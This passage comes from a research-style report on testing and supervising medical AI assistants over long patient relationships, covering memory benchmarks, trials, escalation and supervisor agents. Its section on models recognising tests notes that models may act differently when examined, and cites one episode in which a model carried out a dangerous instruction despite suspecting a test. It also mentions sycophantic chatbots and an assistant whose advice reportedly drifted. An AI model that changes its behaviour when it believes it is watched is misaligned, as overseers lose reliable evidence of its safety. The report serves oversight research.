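| Graph plus edited summary | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Full history in view | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| No memory | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |

The summary scored 5 points higher than the graph at week 3 but 12 points lower at week 9, so a developer who tested for three weeks would have chosen the worse option for a longer relationship.

On questions about the earliest period, the summary's accuracy fell from 96% to 72% because it had to drop old material to stay within its limit, while the graph's rose from 94% to 100%. Embedding search stored everything but fell from 89% to 70%, because similar newer notes crowded out the old ones. With the full history in view, the model answered 160 of 162 such questions correctly, so age alone did not make the old facts hard to use. The full history's overall score also rose, which suggests that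 the later questions were somewhat easier, but this doesn't affect comparisons within the same week.

Six users are very few for such a conclusion. The change in ranking favoured the graph for five of them and was zero for the sixth, giving a p-value of 0.063. A second judge from a different company, DeepSeek v3.2, scored more strictly, and its scores favoured the graph for all six. If the length of the history made no difference, all six changes would go in the same direction in 2 of 64 cases, so p is 0.031, the lowest value possible with six users.

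It is less clear whether the combined system does better than reading the full history. At week 9, the first judge scored the combined system higher (93.2% to 88.9%), but the second scored it lower (80% to 84%). This disagreement matters because Spencer has released the combined design as a software library. The combined system did read about half as much text per question.

The complete nine-week histories were also short, at about 5,000 tokens each at most, or roughly half of one session in MedMemoryBench. The summary held about 1,200 tokens. The reversal presumably depends on how far the history exceeds the summary's limit, so a larger summary would delay it and a talkative patient would make it happen sooner.

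Two other findings matter for medicine. In one history, the system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and an entry about a passing cold then replaced it. The most accurate memory system gave 132 wrong answers, and 124 of them were confident false statements rather than responses that the information was missing.

### Patients who react

A simulated user can complain, misunderstand or follow bad advice, so a test can catch drift that a fixed history would miss. But another model generates these reactions, which may be more patient or more consistent than a person's. Actors provide human reactions, but their cost limits the number of visits. In AMIE's study, they returned only twice.

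*REACH-LC*, short for Relational Evaluation of AI in Clinical Horizons – Long Conversation, proposes a way to test medical assistants in dialogues that run over many sessions. The tests would measure whether an assistant keeps to approved methods, whether it escalates in time, and whether its relationship with the patient stays safe. Testers would log each escalation and classify every failure by type. *REACH-LC* proposes settling the details through a Delphi process, in which experts give their opinions in several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. Pilot tests would follow, starting in geriatric psychiatry. *REACH-LC* invites others to develop the protocol, which is not presented as a finished standard.

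Measuring whether an assistant escalates in time fills a gap left by tests that only check whether it ever escalates. Those tests would pass an assistant that sends a patient to a doctor in session 12, after the patient's kidneys have been injured.

### Randomized trials that last weeks

The best-known long trial of a general chatbot comes from MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each of which combined one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice).

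The differences between groups were small. After adjusting for time spent, the neutral voice left people 0.04 points less lonely than text did on a scale from 1 to 4, about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The engaging voice left them 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text did, on a scale from 1 to 5. The adjustment is questionable because people with the engaging voice chose to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 with text), so comparing people who spent equal time undoes some of the benefit of randomisation.

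Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But the trial didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more. Neither of the two preregistered questions in OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concerns the amount of use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the slight fall in loneliness across all groups.

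Newer trials have better comparison groups. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so any effect that built up was in the users. An assistant can therefore have long-term effects that inspecting its memory would not reveal.

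*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* compared 2,028 people who talked to an AI for four weeks with 1,506 others who had one conversation and answered questions a month later. This helps separate the effect of repeated use from the effect of time passing. The relationship-seeking AI initially led by 11 points out of 100 on how engaging people found it, but its lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Letting the AI see earlier chats did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

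*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested memory more directly. It analysed data from 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had summaries of earlier sessions, another's had answers from a survey, and a third's had no personal information. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, and memory made no clear difference to this. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster with the chatbot that had memory, but this result was exploratory.

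The memory group was also less willing to follow advice, but the gap was already there after the first session, before the chatbot had anything to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions on how to personalise answers, which only the personalised chatbots received, may have caused the gap. Any trial of memory should compare its groups after the first session to identify differences that memory didn't cause.

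Some effects take longer than five days to appear. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of a wellbeing app in which users felt more positive than the control group by 0.23 standard deviations at week 4 and 0.33 at week 6.

### Trials with diabetes patients

Trials that measure physical health are rarer. *Interactive Virtual Assistant for Health Promotion Among Older Adults* describes a 12-week randomized trial of a smart speaker for people with type 2 diabetes. HbA1c averaged 7.56% with the speaker and 8.04% with usual care, a difference of 0.48 points (95% interval 0.11 to 0.85). Because HbA1c responds slowly, a much shorter trial would have captured only part of any change. The trial compared having the speaker with not having it, so it can't show whether remembering earlier conversations helped.

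*Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of language-model assistants for diabetes, heart disease and related conditions. Half were technical evaluations without a human assessment. Users generally liked the assistants, but few studies measured behaviour or health, and those that did were mostly pilots, short-term studies or reports on a single patient.

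A much larger trial, *LLM-CoManage*, is planned in China. According to its registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, it will enrol about 6,000 people who have uncontrolled hypertension along with diabetes or high cholesterol. Community doctors will treat one group with the help of a language model and the other as usual. There are no results yet, and the trial won't show how safe an assistant is when patients use it alone, because a doctor will be involved.

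### Following users for a year

Studies of real use can last longer, but they lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and invited them back about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) returned, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots. The study links sustained companionship to lower wellbeing. It uses a statistical correction for the people who dropped out, but that correction depends on assumptions about why they left.

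Dropout can leave the rate of harm very uncertain. If 10% of the 439 people who stayed had come to serious harm, or 44 people, the true share among all 1,182 could be anywhere from 3.7%, if nobody who left was harmed, to 67%, if everybody who left was. Both extremes are implausible, but researchers still need to trace the people who left, because harm can itself cause dropout, as when a patient leaves a health study because they are in hospital. Linking the study to hospital or pharmacy records would help, because those continue after the patient stops answering surveys.

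### How many patients a test needs

A test with no failures doesn't prove that failures are impossible. If each patient-year independently has a chance $p$ of serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ patient-years is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A test that runs for 300 patient-years without a kidney injury shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1% a year. Ruling out the rate that bpac nz cites for all three drugs together, one harm per 158 patients a year, would take about 474 patient-years without an injury. Ruling out the British study's 7 cases per 10,000 would take about 4,300.

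Even a perfect score on a small safety test can't rule out a substantial failure rate. Spencer planted unreliable claims in emails to see whether each system would repeat them as fact. The graph system repeated none of the 14 claims, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19%. Each probe ran three times, but the 42 clean answers still count as 14 because repeating a question doesn't test a new case.

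Many questions about the same patient have a similar problem, because errors tend to cluster by patient. With $m$ questions per patient and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers about the same patient, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{DE} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

MedMemoryBench asks 1,939 questions about 20 patients, or about 97 each. If we assume that the correlation $\rho$ between results for the same patient is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 96 × 0.05 = 5.8, so the questions carry as much information as about 334 independent ones. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is then about ±5.4 points, compared with ±2.2 if all the questions were independent. Benchmark developers could estimate the real correlation from their own results.

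Adding more questions per patient would barely help, because 20 patients with this correlation can never provide more information than 20 / 0.05 = 400 independent questions. Adding another 20 patients with 97 questions each would double the current equivalent of 334 independent questions. Comparisons between two systems on the same questions are usually more precise than either score alone, because both systems tend to do worse on the same patients.

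### Time to first failure

An average also doesn't show when failures happen. One assistant might make most of its mistakes in the first few sessions, before it knows the patient, and another only after session 50, when its memory has filled up. The second would look safer in a 20-session test, though the first might be safer over a year.

Medical researchers handle this by recording the time until each patient's first event. Let $T$ be the session in which the assistant first gives an unsafe answer. The chance of getting beyond session $t$ without one is

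$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{k \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_k}{n_k}\right)$$

where $n_k$ is the number of patients still in the test and free of failures just before session $k$, and $d_k$ is the number whose first failure comes in that session. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It uses each patient's data for as long as they stay.

Suppose 100 patients start, and 5 of them get an unsafe answer in session 9. Another 20 then leave. In session 40, 6 of the remaining 75 get their first unsafe answer. The estimated chance of reaching session 41 safely is 0.95 × (1 − 6/75), or 87.4%. Subtracting the 11 failures from the original 100 patients would give 89%, but that counts everyone who left as safe. The 87.4% estimate is still too optimistic if patients at higher risk are more likely to leave.

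If the ratio $d_k/n_k$ stays flat, the assistant is about as risky in session 80 as in session 8 for patients who have had no failure so far. A rising ratio suggests a problem that gets worse with time, such as saturation or drift. Developers can also record when a critical fact first disappears from memory, which may happen long before a question reveals the loss.

### When the model recognises the test

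All these numbers are reliable only if the assistant behaves in the test as it would with a real patient. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well because it is being examined, or unusually badly because it concludes that a simulation has no consequences.

Some current models voice suspicions that they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on dangerous requests to robots, presented either as a single question or as a continuing task in which the model acted and saw the results. Where the model's reasoning was visible, it suspected a test in 19% of single-question episodes and 6% of continuing ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the episodes with suspicion. It acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since some scenarios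 could be both easier to recognise as tests and easier to handle safely. In one episode the model noted that the test might call for a refusal, but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. The model's developers compare how often it says it suspects a test during safety tests and during real use, and treat a large difference as a sign that the tests look artificial.

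A test that mentions a drug in one session and asks about a dangerous painkiller in a later one could also look artificial, especially if the sessions in between are bland. One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method that replays a record of real use and adds the test question at the end. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports on a method in which a new model answers at points in past conversations. The rates at which GPT-5.2 took these conversations for tests were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than in traditional tests.

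When a relationship lasts many months, though, replaying real conversations brings back the problem of the fixed history. The patient was responding to advice from an older model. If that model warned against ibuprofen in session 9, the replay can't show what the patient would have written in session 12 if the new model had approved it.

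## Supervising an assistant that serves the same person for months

Tests before release can't rule out failures that are rare or slow to develop, so somebody also has to check the advice that real patients receive. A reviewer who reads one conversation at a time could approve every session in the running example.

### Reviewing the whole course of care

Suppose a nurse reviews session 9, in which the patient asks about ibuprofen. The assistant's answer is clear and polite, gives the correct dose, and suggests seeing a doctor if the pain lasts. The nurse approves the answer because the transcript doesn't mention that the patient takes lisinopril. To find the mistake, the nurse needs a timeline that shows facts from earlier sessions next to the assistant's advice.

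| Session | New fact | Advice | Notes the model received | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes metformin, starts lisinopril | Explains what lisinopril does | None | A |
| 4 | Doctor adds a diuretic | Suggests taking it in the morning | Metformin, lisinopril | A |
| 9 | Knee pain | Allows ibuprofen | Diuretic, two old notes about the knee | B |
| 12 | eGFR of 28 | Explains the result, suggests seeing a doctor this week | Metformin dose | B |

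The last two columns help explain what went wrong. In session 9, the search returned the note about the diuretic but not the one about lisinopril. If the model had received both and still allowed ibuprofen, the developer would need to fix the model instead of the search. The version column lets the developer look for other patients who got the same advice from version B.

The log has to keep the exact notes the model received, because the memory keeps changing. If a background process has rewritten a profile since March, the profile can't show what the model was given in March. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu) proposes measuring how often the model, platform, time and data source are available to someone reviewing AI advice. The proposal is meant for further study and is not a validated measure.

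Nobody has time to read every patient's timeline, so software has to pick out the patients who need attention. It could raise an alert when a patient is taking an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and an NSAID, even if the patient mentioned them months apart. It could compare today's HbA1c target with the one the doctor set, which would reveal a series of small concessions. It could also flag a patient who reports dizziness and then stops writing.

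Some of these alerts would create little work. A clinic with 10,000 patients might have 1,500 who take both blood pressure drugs. In the New Zealand data from 2017, 23% of people on such a pair also filled an NSAID prescription within the year. At that rate the clinic would get about 345 alerts a year, or about seven a week, plus any for ibuprofen bought without a prescription. However, a rule like this catches only the combinations that somebody thought to include.

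Real safety reviews can examine much shorter periods of use. *Real world safety of an artificial intelligence assistant for patients* (Griffiths, Henderson and colleagues) reports on an assistant from Numan, a digital health company, for people taking anti-obesity drugs. Human health coaches checked 26,654 conversations and rated 99% of them safe. A conversation meant all the messages within six hours, so a danger that developed over nine sessions would have been split among nine reviews. The study also lists 33,168 patients, more than the number of conversations, so the average patient had less than one. The 99% rating is therefore weak evidence of safety over long relationships.

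### Getting from an alert to a confirmed action

If the assistant responds to the eGFR of 28 in session 12 by suggesting a doctor's visit, it leaves all the work to the patient. Proper escalation takes several steps, and each can fail.

Numan's programme sent 1,066 conversations (4%) to clinicians, about three a day, because of something the patient had written, such as a report of persistent side effects or a request to change a dose. An escalation trigger based only on the patient's messages would miss session 9, where a harmless question got a dangerous answer. The system should therefore also check new test results and the assistant's replies. For a patient on metformin, an eGFR below 30 should trigger an escalation even if the patient hasn't sent a message.

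The next decision is how soon somebody must act, which can depend on the patient's history as well as the current eGFR. If the eGFR has dropped quickly while the patient was taking ibuprofen, a clinician should hear about it the same day. If the patient is also confused or passing very little urine, they need emergency care. An eGFR that has stayed at 28 for years is less urgent, although metformin would still be a problem.

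The case then has to reach someone who is responsible for it. A shared inbox is risky because each staff member can assume a colleague has dealt with the message. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two clearer arrangements. Mo, a chat assistant from the health company Alan, assigns each conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes. ASHABot, which supports community health workers in India, sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a response.

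The recipient needs a short note and access to the full record. For this patient, the note should give the new and previous eGFR results with their dates, the three prescribed drugs, and any symptoms. It should state that the patient has taken ibuprofen since session 9 and that the assistant approved it, because omitting the assistant's mistake could send the doctor looking for another cause. It should also ask for a specific decision, such as whether to stop metformin today.

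Finally, the system has to confirm that someone acted, not just that a doctor opened the message. The case should stay open until the record shows a decision and the patient knows about it. If the deadline passes first, the case should go to somebody else.

This last check matters because small failures multiply. Suppose the trigger, the choice of urgency, the choice of recipient, the handover note and the recipient's action each work 95% of the time. The whole chain then works only $0.95^5$, or 77%, of the time. If the system notices that nobody has acted and repeats everything after the trigger once, the figure rises to

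$$0.95 \times \left[1 - (1 - 0.95^4)^2\right] \approx 0.92$$

A retry doesn't help when the trigger itself failed, because the system never detected the case. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but a second message to a clinic that is closed for the weekend will fail for the same reason as the first.

### Missed cases and reviewer workload

A more sensitive trigger misses fewer cases but sends more work to people. Let $N$ be the number of sessions, $p$ the share that are dangerous, $s$ the share of dangerous sessions that the software flags, and $f$ the share of safe sessions that it flags by mistake. Then

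$$\text{missed} = Np(1-s), \qquad \text{reviews} = N\left[ps + (1-p)f\right]$$

Suppose 10,000 patients each have two sessions a week, and 20 of those 20,000 sessions are dangerous. Each review takes six minutes. The detection rates below are made up, but they follow the usual pattern, in which the last few cases take the most work to find.

| Setting | Flags among dangerous / safe sessions | Dangerous sessions missed | False alarms | Hours of review per week |
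|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% / 0.5% | 6 | 100 | 11 |
| Medium | 90% / 4% | 2 | 799 | 82 |
| Loose | 95% / 15% | 1 | 2,997 | 302 |

Moving from the strict setting to medium finds four additional dangerous sessions a week and takes about 18 extra hours for each one. Moving from medium to loose finds one more and takes another 220 hours. Numan's rate of 4% would send 800 sessions a week to clinicians here, roughly the workload of the medium setting.

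Reviewers also make mistakes, and probably make more when nearly every alert is false. If they recognise 95% of the real cases flagged under the strict setting, 90% under medium and 70% under loose, they catch 13.3, 16.2 and 13.3 cases a week respectively. They therefore do 26 times as much work under the loose setting as under the strict one without catching any more cases.

A clinic can't learn how many cases it misses by reading only the flagged ones. Random checks barely help, since under the medium setting a sample of 200 unflagged sessions has about a 2% chance of including one of the two missed cases. Inserting simulated patients with known dangers and counting how many go unflagged would be more informative, as long as nobody mistakes them for real people.

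Grouping alerts by patient also helps. Five alerts about the same three drugs need only one decision, and a reviewer who sees them together can spot a pattern. As with stored memories, a single cutoff for all alerts makes little sense, because a missed kidney injury does far more harm than a misunderstanding about what the patient ate.

### Why memory isn't the same as follow-up

An assistant can remember the eGFR and still never ask whether anyone dealt with it. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* that developers too often reduce long-term support to storing, retrieving and summarising past conversations. They propose a four-layer framework instead.

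| Layer | What it requires | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | A consistent account of facts, reasoning and people's roles | Keeps the drugs together with who prescribed them |
| Continuity | Follow-up on unresolved concerns and goals | Asks about the kidney result until a doctor has acted |
| Adaptation | Revising advice and the assumptions behind it | No longer treats the old metformin dose as safe |
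| Agency | Adjusting who takes the initiative | Contacts the doctor about the kidneys, but leaves the choice of exercise to the patient |

In the framework's continuity layer, follow-up means bringing back unfinished matters according to their risk, instead of sending generic reminders. Alignment means tying each recommendation to the person's longer-term goals. Accountability means tracking progress, including partial gains and setbacks. This is narrower than the usual meaning because it doesn't cover who must act. The framework covers that mostly in its other layers, where the assistant records who is responsible for what and the parties can renegotiate those responsibilities.

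Lin and colleagues apply this to a patient going home after a hospital stay for heart failure. A reminder app can report a missed tablet or a rise in weight. Their proposed agent would connect the two, compare them with the discharge plan, and show the clinician the same timeline the patient sees. It would check in often during the risky first weeks and less often once the patient is stable, while still watching for changes.

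The layers can conflict. An assistant that keeps old conclusions may treat a guess from March as an established fact, but if it revises everything, it loses continuity between sessions. Lin and colleagues suggest labelling each conclusion as tentative or confirmed and recording its basis. These labels would also make drift in the HbA1c target easier to spot.

Their paper is a perspective, based on about 40 earlier studies and discussions within the team. They built and tested nothing, so there is no evidence that an assistant with all four layers is safer than one with a good memory and a reliable alarm. The suggested checks also lack pass marks. For example, one check is whether reliance on the agent falls "appropriately" over time, which two evaluators could easily judge differently. The paper leaves legal responsibility to future rules in each country. Its most useful contribution is the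 requirement that a system keep track of unfinished business, because a developer can test that directly by leaving a blood result unanswered and seeing what the system does.

### Doctors who approve the advice afterwards

Vedadi and colleagues on Google's AMIE team tried giving the responsibility to a physician. Their version of the system, g-AMIE, asks patients about their symptoms and history but may not give a diagnosis or personal treatment advice. A second agent checks each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. When the conversation ends, the system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician later reads and edits both, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

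The test used 60 fictional cases with actors as patients. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked under the same restrictions. More experienced doctors reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview. They accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Reviewing took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

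Approval was a poor sign of quality, though. Independent physicians judged the reviewing doctor's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In the other half, they usually disagreed with how the doctor had edited the notes. They judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13, a difference that is borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05 on a sign test). Vedadi and colleagues suspect that these physicians' usual standards don't work well for long AI-written notes. In interviews, the reviewing doctors said the task took a lot of effort and they had too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient.

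The doctors consistently corrected facts that g-AMIE had made up or recalled incorrectly, and they often added tests or more urgent care. But they reviewed one conversation at a time. g-AMIE fills in the note's list of current medicines from what the patient says in that conversation, so a patient who mentions only a sore knee could get the same approved message whether or not they take lisinopril.

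The time saved is also too small for daily use. A doctor who can hold 30 text consultations a day could review about 50 conversations instead. Over 220 working days, that is 11,000 reviews, enough for 110 patients with 100 sessions each. Approval in advance makes more sense for a few decisions, such as changing a dose, than for routine conversations about meals. Waiting for approval also causes delay. A patient whose knee hurts on Saturday may take ibuprofen before a doctor reads the assistant's draft on Monday.

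### A second AI as supervisor

ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, wants AI to manage heart patients between visits without routine approval by a doctor. Its ADVOCATE programme is paying for a clinical agent to do this and a separate agent to supervise it. ARPA-H expects the clinical agent to change some prescriptions on its own, according to its call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026). The supervisory agent has to decide whether each output can go ahead or needs a clinician. It also keeps audit logs, watches for declining performance, and can switch the clinical agent into a safe mode.

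ADVOCATE's manager, Haider Warraich, considers the supervisor the harder part, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. ARPA-H has since chosen the teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are building clinical agents for heart failure, and Stanford University is building the supervisor. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will try the systems in their hospitals and clinics, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory will be the outside evaluator.

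The call sets numerical targets for the end of the second year. Serious errors by the clinical agent should stay below 3%, and the supervisor should score above 95% at judging whether the clinical agent is accurate. If evaluators counted only the share of correct judgements, a supervisor that approved everything would pass, because with an error rate of 3% it would be right 97% of the time. The evaluators therefore need a separate score for the share of serious errors that the supervisor catches.

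Even a high catch rate leaves some risk over a long relationship. Suppose 3% of actions contain a serious error and the supervisor stops 95% of those. Then 0.15% of actions are serious errors that get through. Over 100 independent actions, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0015)^{100} \approx 0.14$$

This is far better than the 95% chance without a supervisor, but only if the supervisor's mistakes are independent of the clinical agent's. For this reason, ARPA-H requires the teams to develop and train the two agents separately. Separate training doesn't help if both agents read the same faulty record. For example, if the record omits ibuprofen the patient bought at the supermarket, both agents will agree that the patient's drugs are safe.

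Stanford's design saves computing power by working in stages. It filters for unusual outputs, screens with rules, and then uses an auditing agent that investigates in depth and explains its judgement of each claim. If the rules check only the outputs that the filter flags, the design could miss the knee-pain error, because approving ibuprofen for a sore knee is a very common answer and might never be compared with the drug list. Updoc puts a safeguard in the clinical agent itself, where every proposed action must pass rules written by clinicians before it happens. This suits prescriptions, but in ordinary conversation it would cover advice about an over-the-counter painkiller only if the developers decided to count that advice as an action.

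The plan includes randomized comparisons with usual care, which will count hospital stays, emergency visits, deaths from heart disease and serious adverse events. Those studies come after the two-year development period, so as of December 2026 they are still far off. The clinical teams must apply for FDA authorization within 24 months of their contracts.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah already lets AI do a narrower task without a doctor's approval. In a pilot with the company Doctronic, a chatbot renews residents' existing prescriptions. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah was the first US state to do this and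 that its medical board wanted the pilot halted.

The board's objection had apparently not ended the pilot by October, when *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described it in the present tense, as a response to a severe shortage of clinicians.

A prescription that was right last year may be wrong now, so renewal is a longitudinal task, even though it looks like a good first task because a doctor has already chosen the drug. In the running example, the patient could ask for more metformin the day after the eGFR result of 28. The request would contain nothing new, and the dose would match the old prescription. The renewal is safe only if the system looks for the latest kidney result and stops if it can't find a recent one.

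Refusing renewals too often would also do harm. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment may stop taking them. A fair evaluation would therefore compare patients whose prescriptions the AI renews with similar patients who have to wait for a doctor. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the Utah pilot.

Agreement between the chatbot and doctors would be weaker evidence. Most renewals are routine, so a system that approved all of them would agree with doctors most of the time. Even if none of 250 renewals of a drug were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.2%.

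### What patients can check and correct

Patients are the only people present in every session, and if they can see the assistant's list, they can correct an outdated dose in seconds. The earlier calculation assumed a 1% chance of damage per session and no repairs, and 37 of 100 sessions used a faulty record. If the patient checked the list every eight sessions and corrected every error, that number would fall to about 4. If the patient noticed only half of the errors at each check, it would fall to about 10.

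These figures suggest a simple medicines page would be worth building. It should be short, give the date and source of each entry, and include drugs the assistant believes the patient has stopped. A long narrative profile is harder to check because nothing in it shows that a diuretic is missing.

Patients can't find every error this way. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) points out that people without clinical training often can't verify health advice, and that about 80 million Americans have limited health literacy. The assistant also may not use a correct list, as the tests of allergy recall and macaron recipes showed.

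Corrections can introduce errors too. If a patient deletes lisinopril from their medicines list because they dislike being reminded of it, the assistant may later approve ibuprofen. Lin and colleagues accept that people should be able to take back their data, but want the assistant to adjust to the gap and be open about how it limits the advice. The assistant could, for example, delete the entry but keep a neutral note that the list may be incomplete. The next time the patient asks about a painkiller, it would ask what else they take instead of assuming they take nothing else.

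### Rules for systems that change after approval

After a regulator approves an assistant for patients, the developer may replace the underlying model within months. US law lets the FDA authorize some of these changes in advance. A developer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the developer will test them, and their risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application, though larger changes may still need one.

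The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and it was part of the original assessment. The requirements for high-risk systems aren't yet in force, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment from July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. EU law on medical devices applies separately.

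Both approaches work better for a new model version than for a growing memory. Two patients can use the same approved version and get very different advice because the assistant has a year of faulty notes on one of them. The software hasn't changed, so a rule about software changes may never apply. A developer could reduce this risk by running each new version on long patient histories, with the old memories attached, and comparing its advice with the previous version's before release. The regulator could then ask for results at session 100 as well as session 1.

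The FDA has not settled how to supervise agents that act on their own. ADVOCATE is meant to help develop rules for this, and Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, linked the programme to the agency's thinking about continuous monitoring. The supervisory agent would be submitted for qualification as a tool for evaluating medical devices, a different status from the one sought for the clinical agent.

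Many consumer assistants may avoid these rules altogether. Liu and Liu describe a gap between general wellness products and regulated medical software. A company can market an assistant as non-clinical even though people use it to interpret symptoms and choose drugs. They argue that regulators should classify a system by what it enables people to do. Numan's assistant, for example, was designed to give only lifestyle support, but 87 of 576 categorised conversations (15%) were about side effects or medication.

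Courts may have to decide some of these questions first. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, the suit alleges that the chatbot first told him to see a physician, but dropped that advice in later conversations and went on to suggest specific drug regimens.

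These are one side's allegations. OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company says newer models are better at recognising when someone needs care. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. If the case depends on how the advice changed, the court will need the whole sequence of conversations, and ideally a record of which model and memories produced each answer.

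### Monitoring a whole history without exposing it

The records that make supervision possible also describe the person's life in detail. A reviewer who follows a kidney patient for a year may end up reading about the patient's drinking, marriage and mental health.

There is still a good argument for keeping such records. A reviewer needs the earlier sessions to find the error in session 9 or notice drift. A patient harmed by an assistant also needs evidence of what it told them, and without a log the company's account may be the only one. Doctors keep long records for similar reasons, and most patients want their doctor to remember an allergy from one visit to the next.

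Doctors work under stricter privacy rules than many companies that run consumer assistants. Liu and Liu explain that the US health privacy law, HIPAA, generally covers only certain organisations, such as healthcare providers and insurers, and the companies that handle data for them, so many conversations with consumer assistants fall outside it. Companies may keep these conversations to improve their models or combine them with other data for advertising and profiling. Users may wrongly assume that a sympathetic assistant owes them the same confidentiality as a doctor.

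Removing names gives less protection as a history grows. Suppose each fact about a person is true of 1 in 20 people, and the facts are independent. In a country of 330 million, five such facts fit about 100 people:

$$330{,}000{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^5 \approx 103$$

A set of seven facts matches 0.26 people on average, so a set that matches a real patient will usually match nobody else. Real facts overlap more than this estimate assumes, but a year of sessions contains far more than seven. Monitoring could also make the assistant less safe if patients who expect strangers to read their messages leave out a relapse or an embarrassing symptom.

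Better design can ease the conflict between supervision and privacy. A program can check for dangerous drug combinations using a short coded list, without anyone reading the conversations. When it raises an alert, the reviewer can start with the relevant facts and open more of the history only if necessary, while a log records who looked at what. Liu and Liu propose tiered consent, which could let someone agree to automated drug checks but not to the use of their conversations for training.

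Checking a coded drug list works less well for gradual harms. The list won't show that an assistant has spent two months agreeing with a patient who wants to stop treatment. Detecting that requires the conversations or a summary of them, and a summary can omit the important part. It seems reasonable to make the drug check a condition of getting personal medication advice, and to ask patients separately before any human reads their full conversations, except in emergencies. Patients who refuse to have their conversations read would get less protection against gradual harms, and the assistant should tell them so.

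Deletion is the hardest case because the audit log contains copies of the same facts. If a patient deletes a diagnosis and the log keeps it, the deletion is incomplete, but if the log loses it too, nobody can later explain an answer that relied on it. A company could move the deleted fact to an archive that the assistant can't use, open the archive only for an investigation or at the patient's request, and erase the fact after a fixed period. That period would have to be long enough for slow harms to appear. A kidney injury might come to light within weeks, but damage from a loosened blood-sugar target can take years to show.
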